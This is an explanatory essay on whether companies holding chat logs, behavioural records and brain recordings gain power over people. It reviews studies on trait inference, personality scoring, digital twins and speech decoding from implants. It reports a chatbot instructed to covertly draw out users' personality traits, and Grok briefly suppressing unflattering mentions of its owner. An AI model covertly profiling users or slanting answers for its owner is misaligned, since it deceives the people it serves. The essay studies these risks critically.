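# Concentrated control of data about human minds: risks to power and equality

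## What data about minds are and what power over others means

Data about minds are records from which someone can read or infer a person's thoughts, beliefs, emotions, traits or intentions. They include conversations with chatbots, search and purchase histories, measurements of heart rate or gaze and, on a small scale so far, recordings of brain activity. A few technology companies, controlled by a few people, hold growing collections of these records. Since the 2010s, lawyers, neuroscientists and critics of the technology industry have asked whether these collections give whoever owns them power over everyone else. The question concerns equality as well as privacy, because the people in the records have no comparable information about the companies or their owners.

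A hypothetical woman has used ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, for two years. She began with work emails, later asked about her symptoms and the tablets her doctor had prescribed, and now writes late at night about whether to leave her husband. Under OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), the company collects her name, date of birth and payment details, her prompts and uploaded files, the times she uses the service, and her approximate location. If she connects her address book, OpenAI uploads that too, including the details of people who have never used its products. On the Free and Go plans, it uses personal data to choose the advertisements she sees, subject to her settings, and advertisers may tell it what she has bought. It may also pass her data to the authorities where the law requires. Her account of the marriage gives OpenAI information about her husband too, although nobody asked him. Economists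 call it a data externality when one person's data reveal facts about others who did not agree to share them.

OpenAI holds both users' conversations and a digest of them, which ChatGPT compiles through a feature called memory. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from 80 regular users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who had donated their histories for research. For 96% of the entries, the researchers found no request to remember anything. About half of the entries (52%) held psychological information, for example that a named user "has a fear of failure, particularly related to making major career decisions". The memories of 35% of participants included health information, although OpenAI tells users that it trains ChatGPT not to remember health details unless they ask. These percentages are rough because the sample is small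 and a language model labelled the entries. On the legal categories of personal data, the model agreed with human annotators about 74% of the time.

A larger audit, *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026), found a similar pattern among 1,057 users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, who had written a median of 427 prompts each. About 21% of the conversations contained personal health information, two thirds of it low-risk material such as an age mentioned in a question about diet. Users had not explicitly requested 95% of the memory entries. Zaman and Hoque argue that memory turns passing complaints into lasting traits, and they give examples such as a question about a cough that became a standing entry. Their counts support this claim less well than their examples do, because symptoms made up 16% of the health disclosures in conversations but only 4% of those in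 memory.

Both teams studied an older version of the feature. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a 2026 announcement, describes a background process that draws on many conversations, over several years where they exist, and keeps an updated picture of the user. The woman can look at a summary of this picture, but OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that the summary may omit details. It also warns that memory can draw on a connected Gmail account and that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it.

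### What people say, do and emit

Her conversations belong to the plainest class of data about minds, which is what people say. That class also includes emails, posts and voice messages, but *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) singles out chat histories as "a new kind of personal record", long and full of health, work, family and belief in a way that search queries never were. People choose their words, though, and can lie or leave things out.

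People's actions are harder to fake than what they say. Their searches, purchases, movements and even typing rhythm reveal information they didn't mean to give. *Four ethical priorities for neurotechnologies and AI* (Yuste and Goering, 2017) cites research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which typing patterns on personal devices pointed to Parkinson's disease earlier than the usual diagnosis would.

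Bodies and brains also produce data about minds. Neural data, meaning recordings of nervous-system activity, get most of the attention but are a small part of the whole. The World Economic Forum (2025) points out that heart-rate variability can indicate stress and eye-tracking can show attention and mental load, with varying accuracy, so equally sensitive inferences are possible without a brain sensor. *Beyond neural data* (Magee, Ienca and Farahany, 2024) groups such signals as cognitive biometrics. For the same reason, the definition used here depends on what someone can infer from a record, regardless of its source. An awkward consequence is that the category grows as inference improves. People could infer little about a shopper's state of mind from a 1995 supermarket receipt until they had the software and comparison data to interpret it.

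### Profiles and general models

A company can know the woman in two ways. It can have an individual profile, which is whatever it knows or infers about her as an identified person. It can also have a general model, trained on many people's data, which predicts how people respond, including those who gave no data. Much of what follows about power, and nearly everything about remedies, depends on this difference.

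Deleting a conversation shrinks the woman's profile but leaves the general model much as it was. OpenAI promises to remove the conversation within 30 days, with exceptions for security and legal duties. It also makes an exception for content that she had allowed it to use for improving its models, if it has already removed her identity from that content and detached it from her account. Deletion also doesn't undo training that has already taken place.

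The simplest general model is the average answer of *n* people to a yes-or-no question, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. Removing one person changes that average by at most 1/*n*, which is one millionth for a million people. Real models are far more complicated and sometimes memorise unusual passages word for word, so one person's data can leave a stronger trace than that. But the regularities that make a model useful come from many people's data, so no one person can remove them by withdrawing their own.

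Binz and colleagues built such a model, called Centaur, by training the language model Llama 3.1 further on behaviour from 160 psychology experiments. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) notes that Centaur matched human behaviour better than established cognitive models did, including on tasks absent from its training. A newer system, Chiron, estimates an individual's psychological attributes from their personal records and then predicts answers that the researchers have held back. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026), its developers report a mean accuracy of 0.504 across 29 domains of behaviour, against 0.393 to 0.418 for leading general-purpose language models. Chiron also outperformed those models on people who were not in its training data. This is a clear gain, but a score near one half still leaves much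 of any one person's behaviour unpredicted.

Chiron also shows how the two forms of knowledge combine. The general model provides the rule for making predictions from records, and the profile provides the records. One such combination is a digital twin, a language model given one person's records so that it answers new questions as that person would. With a good enough rule, a company needs very little data from each new person. This creates a problem for consent. Yuste and Goering warned in 2017 that neural data from people who willingly share it, together with large amounts of ordinary data, could support "good enough" conclusions about people who refuse.

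### Power and leverage

Power-to is the capacity to get something done, while power-over is the capacity to get other people to do or accept something. If OpenAI studied the woman's conversations and found that ChatGPT gave poor advice about her tablets, it would gain power-to, and she would be better off. A company would gain power-over if it learned from the same conversations that she dreads losing her health insurance in a divorce, and priced a policy accordingly.

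Leverage is power over someone in a particular dealing, meaning the ability to get them to accept terms or act in ways they would not have without the use of data about them. Prediction alone does not give leverage. A shopkeeper who knows that a customer will buy an umbrella when it rains, and sells it to her at the shelf price, has gained none. He needs a way to act on the knowledge. He could threaten to disclose a secret, fit a sales pitch to her worries, or use personalised pricing, which sets each customer's price from an estimate of what that customer would pay. She must also lack an easy way out, since a rival shop next door would remove much of his leverage.

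Power is concentrated in a society when a small group makes important decisions for everyone else without effective checks. These checks include courts, elections, competitors, the press and employees who can refuse an order. A company with slight leverage over each of a hundred million customers might still lose a lawsuit, an antitrust case or its market. Whether such small advantages add up to control is an empirical question.

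### The argument in five links

The case for worry runs from the records to the institutions in five steps, each of which can fail separately.

1. Collection. Companies record what people say, do and emit. This fails where people keep things to themselves, where software runs on their own devices and sends nothing back, or where the law prevents the recording.
2. Inference. The holder works out things that people have not stated. This fails if the guesses are wrong, or no better than anyone could make from a person's age and postcode.
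3. Concentration in few hands. One suspected cause is a data feedback loop, in which more users yield more data, which improve the product, which attracts more users. The link fails if rivals can buy the data, copy them or do without them.
4. Leverage over individuals. The holder uses its knowledge to win better terms, to persuade or to coerce. This fails if people can go elsewhere, if they notice and resist, or if a message that works on everybody works nearly as well as one made for a single person.
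5. Lasting control of institutions. The holder turns its advantages into decisions that others can no longer reverse. One possible route is epistemic interference, which means wearing down people's ability to understand events and coordinate in their own interest, deliberately or not. This link fails if courts, elections and rival centres of power go on working, or if the holders fall out with one another.

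Someone who finds each of the five steps in this argument plausible may still be too confident of the conclusion. Suppose, for illustration, that each step is 80% likely given that the earlier ones hold. The probability that all five hold is then 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

Data about minds can harm people without leading to concentrated power. A vindictive employer with one worker's chat history can do serious damage without a monopoly or any control over the state. A small group could also take control of institutions with hardly any data about minds, through money, force or command of advanced AI systems. The AI-governance literature usually starts with this second case.

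### Where the argument comes from

Shoshana Zuboff, an emeritus professor at Harvard Business School, made the best-known economic version of this argument. In *Caveat Usor*, she defines surveillance capitalism as a system that claims private human experience as free raw material and turns it into behavioural data for production and sale. She writes that companies found early on that even freely given data contained more predictive information than they needed to improve the service, such as a person's use of exclamation marks or the colour saturation of her photographs. In an interview with the journalist Julia Angwin, she described the products as predictions of what people will do and compared the trade in them to trading pork belly futures.

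Zuboff calls the result epistemic inequality, the gap between what people can know and what others can know about them. Her main example is Mario Costeja González, a Spanish lawyer whose name still brought up an old foreclosure notice in Google's search results years after he had settled the matter. In 2014 the Court of Justice of the European Union found in his favour. Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, complained of a collision between a right to be forgotten and a right to know. Zuboff argues that only one right was in dispute, the right to know about one man's past, and that the court took it from Google and gave it to him. Her central claim is that "unequal knowledge about us produces unequal power over us." But unequal knowledge does not always produce unequal power. The shopkeeper with the umbrella knows more about his customer than she knows about him, yet he has no more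 power over her than before.

Neuroscientists have raised a related worry. In May 2017, a group that included researchers, clinicians, ethicists and staff of Google and the brain-technology company Kernel met at Columbia University. Writing for the group, Yuste and Goering named four concerns: privacy and consent, agency and identity, augmentation, and bias. They wanted neural data to stay private unless a person opts in. They also called for strict regulation of its sale, perhaps modelled on the ban on selling human organs, and for new treaty clauses to protect what they called neurorights. Much of this was about future technology, since devices at the time could read a few dozen neurons at most. *Brain Data in Context* (2024) objects that focusing on what is special about brain data may weaken the push for better privacy law in general.

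In the interview *The Battle for Your Brain* (Grimm and Farahany, 2024), Nita Farahany, a law professor at Duke University, discusses what she calls cognitive liberty, a right to self-determination over one's brain and mental experiences. She dates her proposal to 2012, when she asked whether the US Constitution would protect criminal defendants from having the state read their mental states and concluded that it probably would not. The right includes the freedom to change one's mind, whether by drinking a glass of wine or earning a law degree. It also includes mental privacy, which society may weigh against other interests, and freedom of thought, which is absolute but narrow. Farahany says that many of the threats go well beyond neurotechnology. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books objected that a right gives little protection to people willing to waive it, and that Farahany herself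 expects people to trade their brain data for services, as they once traded their search histories.

Recent writers put more stress on who the owners are. Early in 2026 the Norwegian Language Council chose *tekoligark* (tech oligarch) as its word of the year for 2025, and an editorial in the Norwegian Medical Association's journal, *Tech oligarchs on the brain*, took up the term. It notes that men who control large platforms also back companies that make brain implants: Elon Musk has Neuralink, Jeff Bezos is a co-owner of Synchron, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has Merge Labs. Altman could come to oversee both people's conversations and recordings from their brains. There are few such recordings so far, as Neuralink had implanted its device in at least 13 people when the editorial appeared. The editorial also cites a 2024 survey in which 29 of 30 neurotechnology companies set no stated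 limit on the neural data they could collect, though they may collect far less than they allow themselves to.

Courtney Radsch (2026), in *The Battle for Cognitive Liberty in the Age of Corporate AI*, combines Farahany's language of rights with a critique of monopoly. Radsch, who directs the Center for Journalism and Liberty at the Open Markets Institute, argues that a handful of corporations are building a system of "cognitive capture" that mediates perception, preference and even emotion. She attributes it to market concentration, business models that depend on surveillance, and the lack of enforceable rights to freedom of thought. One of her examples is Musk's chatbot Grok, which briefly suppressed unflattering mentions of Musk and of President Donald Trump. In that case an owner's interests shaped what a chatbot told people, but this required no knowledge of any user's mind. Controlling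 a chatbot gives its owner some influence over everyone who uses it, and how much knowledge of each user adds to that influence is a separate question.

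## What chat logs and behavioural records reveal about a person

A company's inferences about a user can add to its influence only if they are accurate. Researchers have tested this accuracy by asking people to donate their records and comparing a language model's guesses with what the same people report about themselves. The guesses are accurate for country, moderately accurate for gender and much weaker for personality. Predictions of how a person will answer a new question are often little better than those based on age, income and similar facts.

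### How a language model guesses

Suppose someone obtains the woman's chat history with her name removed and wants to know her sex. He gives a language model only the messages she wrote, without ChatGPT's replies, and asks for a guess. The model has learned from a vast amount of text which topics, phrases and writing habits go with which kinds of people, and it applies those associations to her messages.

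Several weak clues can together indicate a user's gender even if no single message does. If a third of users are women, the odds that a given user is a woman are 1 to 2. A clue that appears three times as often in women's chats as in men's raises the odds to 3 to 2, or 60%. A second independent clue of the same strength raises them to 9 to 2 (82%), and a third to 27 to 2 (93%). A language model does not do this calculation explicitly, but the example shows how weak clues add up. The method can fail when clues overlap, as they often do, because the second clue then adds less information than the calculation assumes. It can also fail when an association is false for the people in question, because each further clue based on it then pushes the guess in the wrong direction.

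Anyone with access to a language model can use it to infer a person's traits from their chats. A company can go further and fine-tune a model by training it on chats from people whose traits the company already knows. The model then learns from these examples how text relates to traits.

Early tests used public posts. The Decoder's *GPT-4 can infer your income, location or gender from chats* describes work at ETH Zurich in which GPT-4 inferred personal attributes from Reddit data with up to 85% accuracy. Private chats are a different kind of text, and researchers have only recently obtained large collections of them.

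### What donated ChatGPT histories gave away

S M Mehedi Zaman and Kiran Garimella of Rutgers University paid people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan to donate their complete ChatGPT histories for *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*. The histories held 1.24 million messages in all. A language model labelled 34.5% of the messages as containing personal information. Work and education accounted for 25% of the labelled messages, habits for 19%, and mood or state of mind for 12%. People seldom stated basic facts about themselves outright. Age accounted for 1.5% of the labelled messages and gender for 0.3%. The 34.5% figure is probably an overestimate, because the researchers told the model to assume that whatever a user asked about applied to that user.

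The researchers then removed messages in which users identified themselves, for example by giving their age or writing "as a mother". They also dropped users with ten or fewer messages, which left 1,057 users. They gave the remaining messages to Llama 3.3, a model that anyone can download, and asked it for each user's country, gender and age bracket. The model had to write two or three sentences of reasoning before each answer. They did this 20 times per user, starting with the earliest 5% of the user's history and adding 5% each time.

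They scored the guesses with F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of people given a label who belong to that group. Recall is the share of the group that the model labels correctly. F1 equals 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it runs from 0 to 1 and is low if either part is low. The model correctly labelled 181 of the 360 women among the users, and it labelled 56 men as women. Its precision for women was therefore 181/237, or 0.76, its recall was 181/360, or 0.50, and its F1 was 0.61. For men, F1 was 0.84. The weighted F1 for gender, 0.76, averages these two scores in proportion to the number of women and men.

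| Weighted F1 | Most common answer for everyone | Conventional classifier | Llama 3.3, first 5% of history | Llama 3.3, whole history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.51 |

Removing what people say about themselves does not make a chat history anonymous, but the model's scores are easy to misread. It identified the gender of 76% of users correctly, while guessing "man" every time would have been right for 66%. On age, it barely beat a conventional classifier that used word counts, topics and measures of style. Some of its correct answers on country required no subtle inference, since Brazilians, for example, tend to write in Portuguese.

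The errors were concentrated in particular groups. The model took 165 of the 360 women (46%) for men, put none of the 59 users aged 45 or over in that age group, and recognised only 53% of the Pakistani users as Pakistani. It also placed 113 people in the United States or Britain, although nobody in the sample lived in either. Zaman and Garimella read 600 of the model's explanations and found four stereotypes. The model treated technical topics as male, technical skill as Western, fluent English as American and contemporary interests as young. A model's written reasons are not always what produced its answer, but here the errors fit the stereotypes in the explanations.

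A profile can therefore contain errors that its subject cannot see or correct. A female engineer in Lagos might receive offers meant for an American man and never learn why. More capable models may make fewer such mistakes, though the researchers note that commercial ones might also refuse the task.

OpenAI has little need to guess these facts, since it already collects its users' dates of birth and payment details. The finding matters more for outsiders who receive chat logs with the names removed. It also shows that anyone who holds chat logs could profile people who had deliberately told them very little.

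Chats are not obviously more revealing than search and viewing histories. For 212 of the Indian users, the researchers ran the same test on Google searches, YouTube searches and YouTube viewing histories. ChatGPT logs gave the best results for education (F1 of 0.78), age (0.54) and voting preference (0.52). Google searches did best on gender (0.90) and monthly income (0.62), and YouTube searches did best on religion (0.83), because people look up prayers and rituals. Viewing histories came last on five of the six attributes. Some of these gaps are too small to mean much in a group with only 38 women. The researchers tested each type of record separately, so they did not measure how much a company could infer from several together.

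Voting preference matters more for political power than anything else in that comparison, and it was among the hardest to infer. The model had to classify voters as supporting the ruling party, the main opposition or any other party, and it got many of them wrong even with their chat logs.

### Personality

Personality is harder to test, because there is no official record to check a guess against. Psychologists usually measure the "Big Five" traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) with a questionnaire. Researchers compare a model's scores with the questionnaire's and report a correlation, *r*, which is 0 if the two sets of scores are unrelated and 1 if they line up perfectly. Squaring *r* gives the share of the differences in people's questionnaire scores that the model's guesses account for, so a correlation of 0.4 means they account for 16%.

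*Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?* (Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey, 2026) analysed 62,090 real ChatGPT conversations from 668 people. A small language model, RoBERTa, was fine-tuned to place each person at one of three levels on each personality trait, and in several cases it was more accurate than chance. For extraversion, in chats about relationships and personal reflection, accuracy was 44% above the baseline. This is a relative gain, so if the three levels were equally common and guessing were right 33% of the time, the model would be right about 48% of the time. *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that the highest accuracy was 61%, and that the model did well on agreeableness and emotional stability but poorly on conscientiousness.

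How much a conversation reveals about a person depends on what the chatbot asks. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024) had 566 Americans each send 15 messages to a chatbot built on GPT-4, then used GPT-4 to score them on five personality traits. When the researchers told the chatbot only to be a helpful assistant, the mean correlation between these scores and the users' questionnaire results was 0.12. It rose to 0.22 when they told the chatbot to get to know the user, and to 0.44 when they told it to draw out the five traits covertly. Users rated the covert assessment as no less natural or pleasant than the conversation in which the chatbot was only getting to know them.

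The owner of a chatbot can set the questions it asks instead of waiting for revealing messages, an option that the owner of a search engine mostly lacks. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (Matšenas, Lello and colleagues, 2026) found correlations of 0.38 to 0.58 after 20 short guided chats, in line with the covert assessment, although only 33 people took part.

Studies of longer texts disagree sharply. Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, had three language models infer personality from interviews in which people described recent experiences, many of them stressful. No correlation between the models' scores and the participants' questionnaire scores exceeded 0.27. The one model they checked for consistency gave almost the same scores in repeated runs, which shows that consistent scores can be inaccurate.

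Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, got a much more favourable result with seven commercial models and no special training. The models scored video diaries and recordings of people saying whatever was on their minds, and these scores agreed with the questionnaires about as well as established methods do, or better. The sample was just over 160 people. The University of Michigan's press release, *Say what’s on your mind, and AI can tell*, opens by suggesting that AI may understand people better than their close family and friends do, but later acknowledges that the study did not test AI's judgments against theirs.

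The kind of text may explain part of the disagreement, since people may reveal more when they say whatever comes to mind than when they answer set questions. Training explains another part. Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) used the same interviews in *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*. GPT-5 mini, given only instructions, reached a correlation of 0.16 at best. After the researchers fine-tuned a different model, GPT-4.1 mini, on four fifths of the participants, its scores for the remaining fifth correlated with the questionnaire at 0.72 for conscientiousness and 0.63 for agreeableness. It still failed completely for openness. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* also found, in a large sample, that models without task-specific training did worst.

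The figure of 0.72 comes from a single test group of about 100 people and may overstate how well the method works. The participants came from five earlier studies, of firefighters, people with multiple sclerosis, first-year students and others. If these groups differ in their average traits, a model could score well partly by identifying who was a firefighter. Oddly, conscientiousness was the easiest trait to predict here and the hardest in the ChatGPT histories. The evidence supports the claim that a company can sort users by some traits better than chance, and more accurately if it first collects questionnaires from a few hundred of them. It is too unstable to support the stronger claim that companies can read anyone's character from their chats.

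### Digital twins and how to read their scores

Digital twins, which answer new questions in one person's place, are a more ambitious use of the same records. People do not always give the same answer twice, so developers usually report a twin's accuracy relative to the person's own consistency. Researchers ask the person the same questions again two weeks later, then divide the twin's accuracy by the share of answers the person repeats.

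Suppose people repeat 81% of their answers when asked again. A twin with a score of 0.86 then gets 0.86 × 0.81, or about 70%, of the answers right. If a model that has only the person's demographic details gets about 60% right, its score is 0.74. The twin gets about three answers in ten wrong and beats the demographic model by about ten percentage points, but a reader who sees "86%" may think the twin is nearly a copy of the person.

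The best-known twins come from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), which has since been revised with newer models. An AI interviewed 1,052 Americans about their lives and opinions for roughly two hours each. The researchers gave each transcript to a language model and asked it to answer 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey, as that person would. They removed questions that overlapped with the interview. When participants answered the questions again themselves, they repeated 79.5% of their answers, and the last column below divides each result by that figure.

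| What the prediction used | Answers correct | Share of own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 0.44 |
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 0.75 |
| Demographic details | 60.4% | 0.76 |
| Two-hour interview | 69.4% | 0.87 |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 |
| Interview and survey answers, plus training on other people's answers to the same questions | 75.2% | 0.95 |
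| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 1.00 |

A guesser who knew nothing about the individuals and always gave the most common answer would score 0.75. The interview adds about nine percentage points to what demographic details give, a real gain and more than most companies could get from a postcode. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) makes a similar point about the much-quoted 85% from an earlier version of the study. That figure was also measured relative to people's own consistency, and demographics alone reached about 70%.

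The interviews helped to predict people's opinions on politics, religion and family, but not what they did with money. In five economic games with real stakes, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with a stranger, twins with interviews and survey answers had an average error of 0.29, compared with 0.27 for twins with only demographic details. People's own second attempts differed from their first by 0.21. The twins behaved too much like the rational players of economics textbooks. This suggests that a company that knows a person's life story may not know how she will bargain, although purchase records might predict such choices better than an interview does.

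A second set of digital twins, Twin-2K-500, draws on more than 500 answers from each of about 2,000 Americans. On held-back questions, the twins were about 72% accurate, which is 88% of the rate at which people matched their own answers when asked again. In a harder test, *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) invited the original participants back for 19 new studies, on topics such as hiring algorithms, luxury goods and the sharing of misinformation, and compared 164 outcomes with the twins' answers.

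In both tests of these twins, accuracy measures how close the twin's answer is to the person's. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 scores 0.83. Random answers averaged 0.629, and a language model with no information about the person averaged 0.734. A model with demographic details averaged 0.746, and a twin with the full record averaged 0.748. The last two figures are statistically indistinguishable.

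The full record did help with ranking people. The correlation between twins' and people's answers was 0.20 on average, against 0.15 with demographics alone. Peng and colleagues explain how ranking can improve while accuracy does not. Two people with similar demographics rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model with only demographic details predicts 3 for both and is one point off each time. The twins predict 3 and 5, which are also one point off but put the two people in the right order. A company that wants to find the most anxious tenth of its customers needs only the order, so it can profit from a twin that gets most individual answers slightly wrong. With a correlation of 0.20, though, the twins would put only roughly 56% of pairs of people in the right order, compared with 50% by guessing.

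Park's twins probably did better because opinions about politics and religion are closely related to what people discuss in a two-hour interview about their lives, whereas many of the new studies covered topics that had little to do with the twins' records. The choice of language model seems to matter less. Peng and colleagues tried several, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and none raised the correlation above 0.23.

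*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether digital twins, which are simulations of particular people, could replace some of the participants in a study without spoiling its conclusions. The paper calls this statistical substitutability. In 12 behavioural studies rebuilt from the Twin-2K-500 data, the twins often reproduced the average effect but gave little information about which individuals departed from it. This can happen because an average does not depend on who gave which answer, so shuffling the answers among people at random would leave it unchanged while removing any information about each person. The researchers also tested how partisans think the other side sees them, a topic chosen to favour the twins because knowing a person's party should help. Newer models and richer records improved some measures but did not reliably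 reduce the number of people needed.

A holder of such data can therefore predict a group's behaviour well but its individual members' behaviour poorly. Group predictions are enough for setting a national advertising budget. Leverage over one person requires knowing how she differs from similar people, and the measured gains in predicting those differences are small.

### Diminishing returns

Adding more data about a person soon does less to improve guesses about her basic traits. In the donated ChatGPT histories, the first 5% of a person's messages gave about three quarters of the improvement over always guessing the most common answer for country, about four fifths for gender, and two thirds for age. For someone with 427 prompts, the median in Zaman and Hoque's audit, 5% is about 21 messages. Extra text sometimes reduced accuracy. The model correctly identified the country of 94% of the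 Brazilians from a quarter of their messages, but only 81% from all of them.

Accuracy also levels off with more text for twins and personality scores. Peng and colleagues replaced each person's record of about 128,000 characters with a summary a tenth as long, and the twins did about as well. In the 2025 interview study, Zhu and colleagues got higher correlations from about 1,000 tokens (several hundred words) than from the whole transcript. However, Desmarais reports that the model in the ETH Zurich study did best on people with longer chat histories. Personality may need more text than nationality does, and 5% was the smallest slice that Zaman and Garimella tried.

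New facts about a person's life, by contrast, kept appearing at almost the same rate throughout the donated histories, where the first half of a person's messages contained 52% of that person's disclosures. A few weeks of chats might be enough to guess that the woman is British and in her thirties, but they could not reveal a divorce that she begins to consider a year later. A holder can also search an old history for something particular, such as a debt or an affair, and for that purpose a hundred further messages are as useful as the first hundred.

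A very large store of data should also help in studying people with rare traits. A condition that affects one person in 100,000 will probably not appear in a random sample of 1,000 people, but a service with 100 million users would have about 1,000 cases to learn from. Extra data help less in estimating what share of a population agrees with some statement. A random sample of 1,000 people already has a typical error of at most 1.6 percentage points, and few decisions need the 0.05 points that a sample of a million would give.

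A model may not need private records to predict how ordinary groups differ in their opinions. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system that can run on a laptop and was built without interviews or individual training records. On opinion surveys, it correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups 84% of the time, while always predicting no difference would score 50%. Claude Opus 5, a general commercial model, scored 83% when given a few examples.

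A company with years of everyone's conversations has less of an advantage in inferring stable traits than the amount of data it holds suggests, because a rival with a few weeks of chats and a modest set of questionnaires could make many of the same guesses. But the rival would lack the record of particular events in people's lives, and could not learn of new events on the day people type about them.

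## What recordings of the brain add

A chat log holds only what a person chose to type, but a brain recording might also hold what she kept back, such as an angry reply she composed in her head and never sent. Researchers have used electrodes inside the brain to pick up fragments of such silent speech, but very few people have implants. Headsets can record thousands of people, but their signal is much weaker, and there is little evidence that they can turn a stranger's thoughts into text.

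### How an implant turns brain activity into text

Vance reports in *The Merge* that to fit Neuralink's implant, a surgeon removes a circular piece of skull and a robot sews fine threads carrying electrodes into the motor cortex, which controls movement. The electrodes lie close enough to neurons to register their firing. In many people who have lost their speech to paralysis, the neurons that direct the lips and tongue still fire when they try to talk. A decoder uses this activity to work out the words.

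Most decoders work in two stages. A computer counts the spikes of activity at each electrode every 20 milliseconds, and a neural network converts the counts into probabilities for each phoneme, the units of sound in words. A language model then finds the most likely sentence. To train the network, the person being recorded spends many sessions trying to say sentences that appear on a screen, so the researchers know which words go with which activity. *A Cross-Species Neural Foundation Model for End-to-End Speech Decoding* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a decoder called BIT that can also work in one stage. It passes the network's output straight to a language model that already handles audio, and that model writes the sentence.

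Researchers score decoders by word error rate. They count the words that the decoder got wrong (*S*), left out (*D*) or added (*I*), and divide by the number of words the person meant to say (*N*), so the rate is (*S* + *D* + *I*)/*N*. Suppose someone tries to say "please bring me some cold water before lunch" and the decoder prints "please bring me some old water before". One word is wrong and one is missing, out of eight, so the rate is 25%. All words count equally, so leaving out "not" raises the rate by the same amount as leaving out "please".

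BIT cut the word error rate of one-stage decoding from 24.69% to 10.22%, or from about one word in four to one in ten. That result comes from one participant, T12, and required combining several separately trained copies of the decoder. The other test was on a second participant, T15. Both have amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which destroys the nerve cells that control the muscles. They could still make sounds, but strangers could not understand them. T12 had attempted 12,100 sentences over four months, and T15 had attempted 10,948 over 20 months.

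| Word error rate on attempted speech | T12 | T15 |
|---|---|---|
| BIT, one stage, single copy | 15.67% | 11.06% |
| BIT, one stage, several copies | 10.22% | 7.76% |
| Standard two-stage decoder | 9.76% | 6.67% |
| BIT, two stages, single copy | 6.35% | 4.06% |
| BIT, two stages, several copies | 5.10% | 1.76% |

The older two-stage design is still more accurate. The table also shows that stored recordings can reveal more as decoding software improves. All the scores in a column come from the same held-back sentences, so better software recovered more of what T12 had tried to say without any new recording. A person cannot read through a file of electrode readings to see roughly what it reveals, as she could with her own chat log, and she cannot know what a later decoder will find in it.

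Decoders of this kind already work outside the laboratory. Casey Harrell, who has ALS, used an implant at home for about 3,800 hours and produced about 183,000 sentences, as Constantin (2026) reports in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*. In tests, the system got more than 99% of his words right. Harrell could rate each sentence and correct it with a cursor, according to NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak*. Whoever runs the decoder can learn from these ratings and corrections which words went with which signals, so ordinary use could produce training data.

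Neuralink is testing speech decoding in a trial called VOICE, which plans to include six participants, according to Clinical Trials Finder's *VOICE*. In September 2026 the company released a video of the third participant, a man with ALS named Terry. He communicates by thinking words, which the system speaks aloud, as Quintet (2026) describes in *ALS Patient Speaks Again After Neuralink Turns His Thoughts Into Spoken Words*. According to figures released in October, one participant reached 75 words a minute in the first week of use, with a vocabulary of 125,000 words and a word error rate of 5.8%, or about one word in 17.

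The October figures show that someone who wants to communicate through the implant can do so quickly, but they don't measure how much it picks up from someone who doesn't want to. 江流川 (2026), in *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名*, describes the method as decoding attempts to speak. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026), points out that Neuralink did not say what task the participant performed.

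### Silent words

Trying to speak takes effort, and people seldom do it by accident. Silent speech is more private. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025) tested how much of it an implant can pick up in T12, T15 and two other people with paralysis. When three of the four imagined saying sentences from a 50-word vocabulary, the decoder's word error rate ranged from 14% to 33%. With a 125,000-word vocabulary, which is closer to ordinary conversation, two of them had error rates from 26% to 54%. A decoder trained only on attempted speech also recognised silent words better than chance.

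The volunteers in those tests were asked to think words, but Kunz and colleagues also looked for words that nobody had asked for. T12 memorised a sequence of three arrows, such as up, right, up, and after a wait moved a joystick to match. From brain activity during the wait, the researchers could identify the arrows better than chance, presumably because T12 was silently repeating their names. They could not do so with a single arrow, which hardly needs rehearsing, or with a drawing of three lines, which is easier to remember as a picture. The signal grew stronger when T12 deliberately used words to remember the arrows.

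In another test, T15 and T16 counted coloured shapes on a screen, and the decoder's numbers tended to rise as they counted. The researchers then asked participants to think about something of their own, such as a favourite film quotation. The decoder produced more words than when they tried to clear their minds, but most of its sentences were gibberish. An implant can therefore detect a person counting or rehearsing a short list, but it cannot yet decode an unprompted train of thought.

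The electrodes also picked up words that people only heard or read. When T16 listened to one of seven words, the researchers identified it 92% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. An implant could therefore record some of what other people say to its wearer. This would be a new kind of data externality, though a microphone would capture speech far better.

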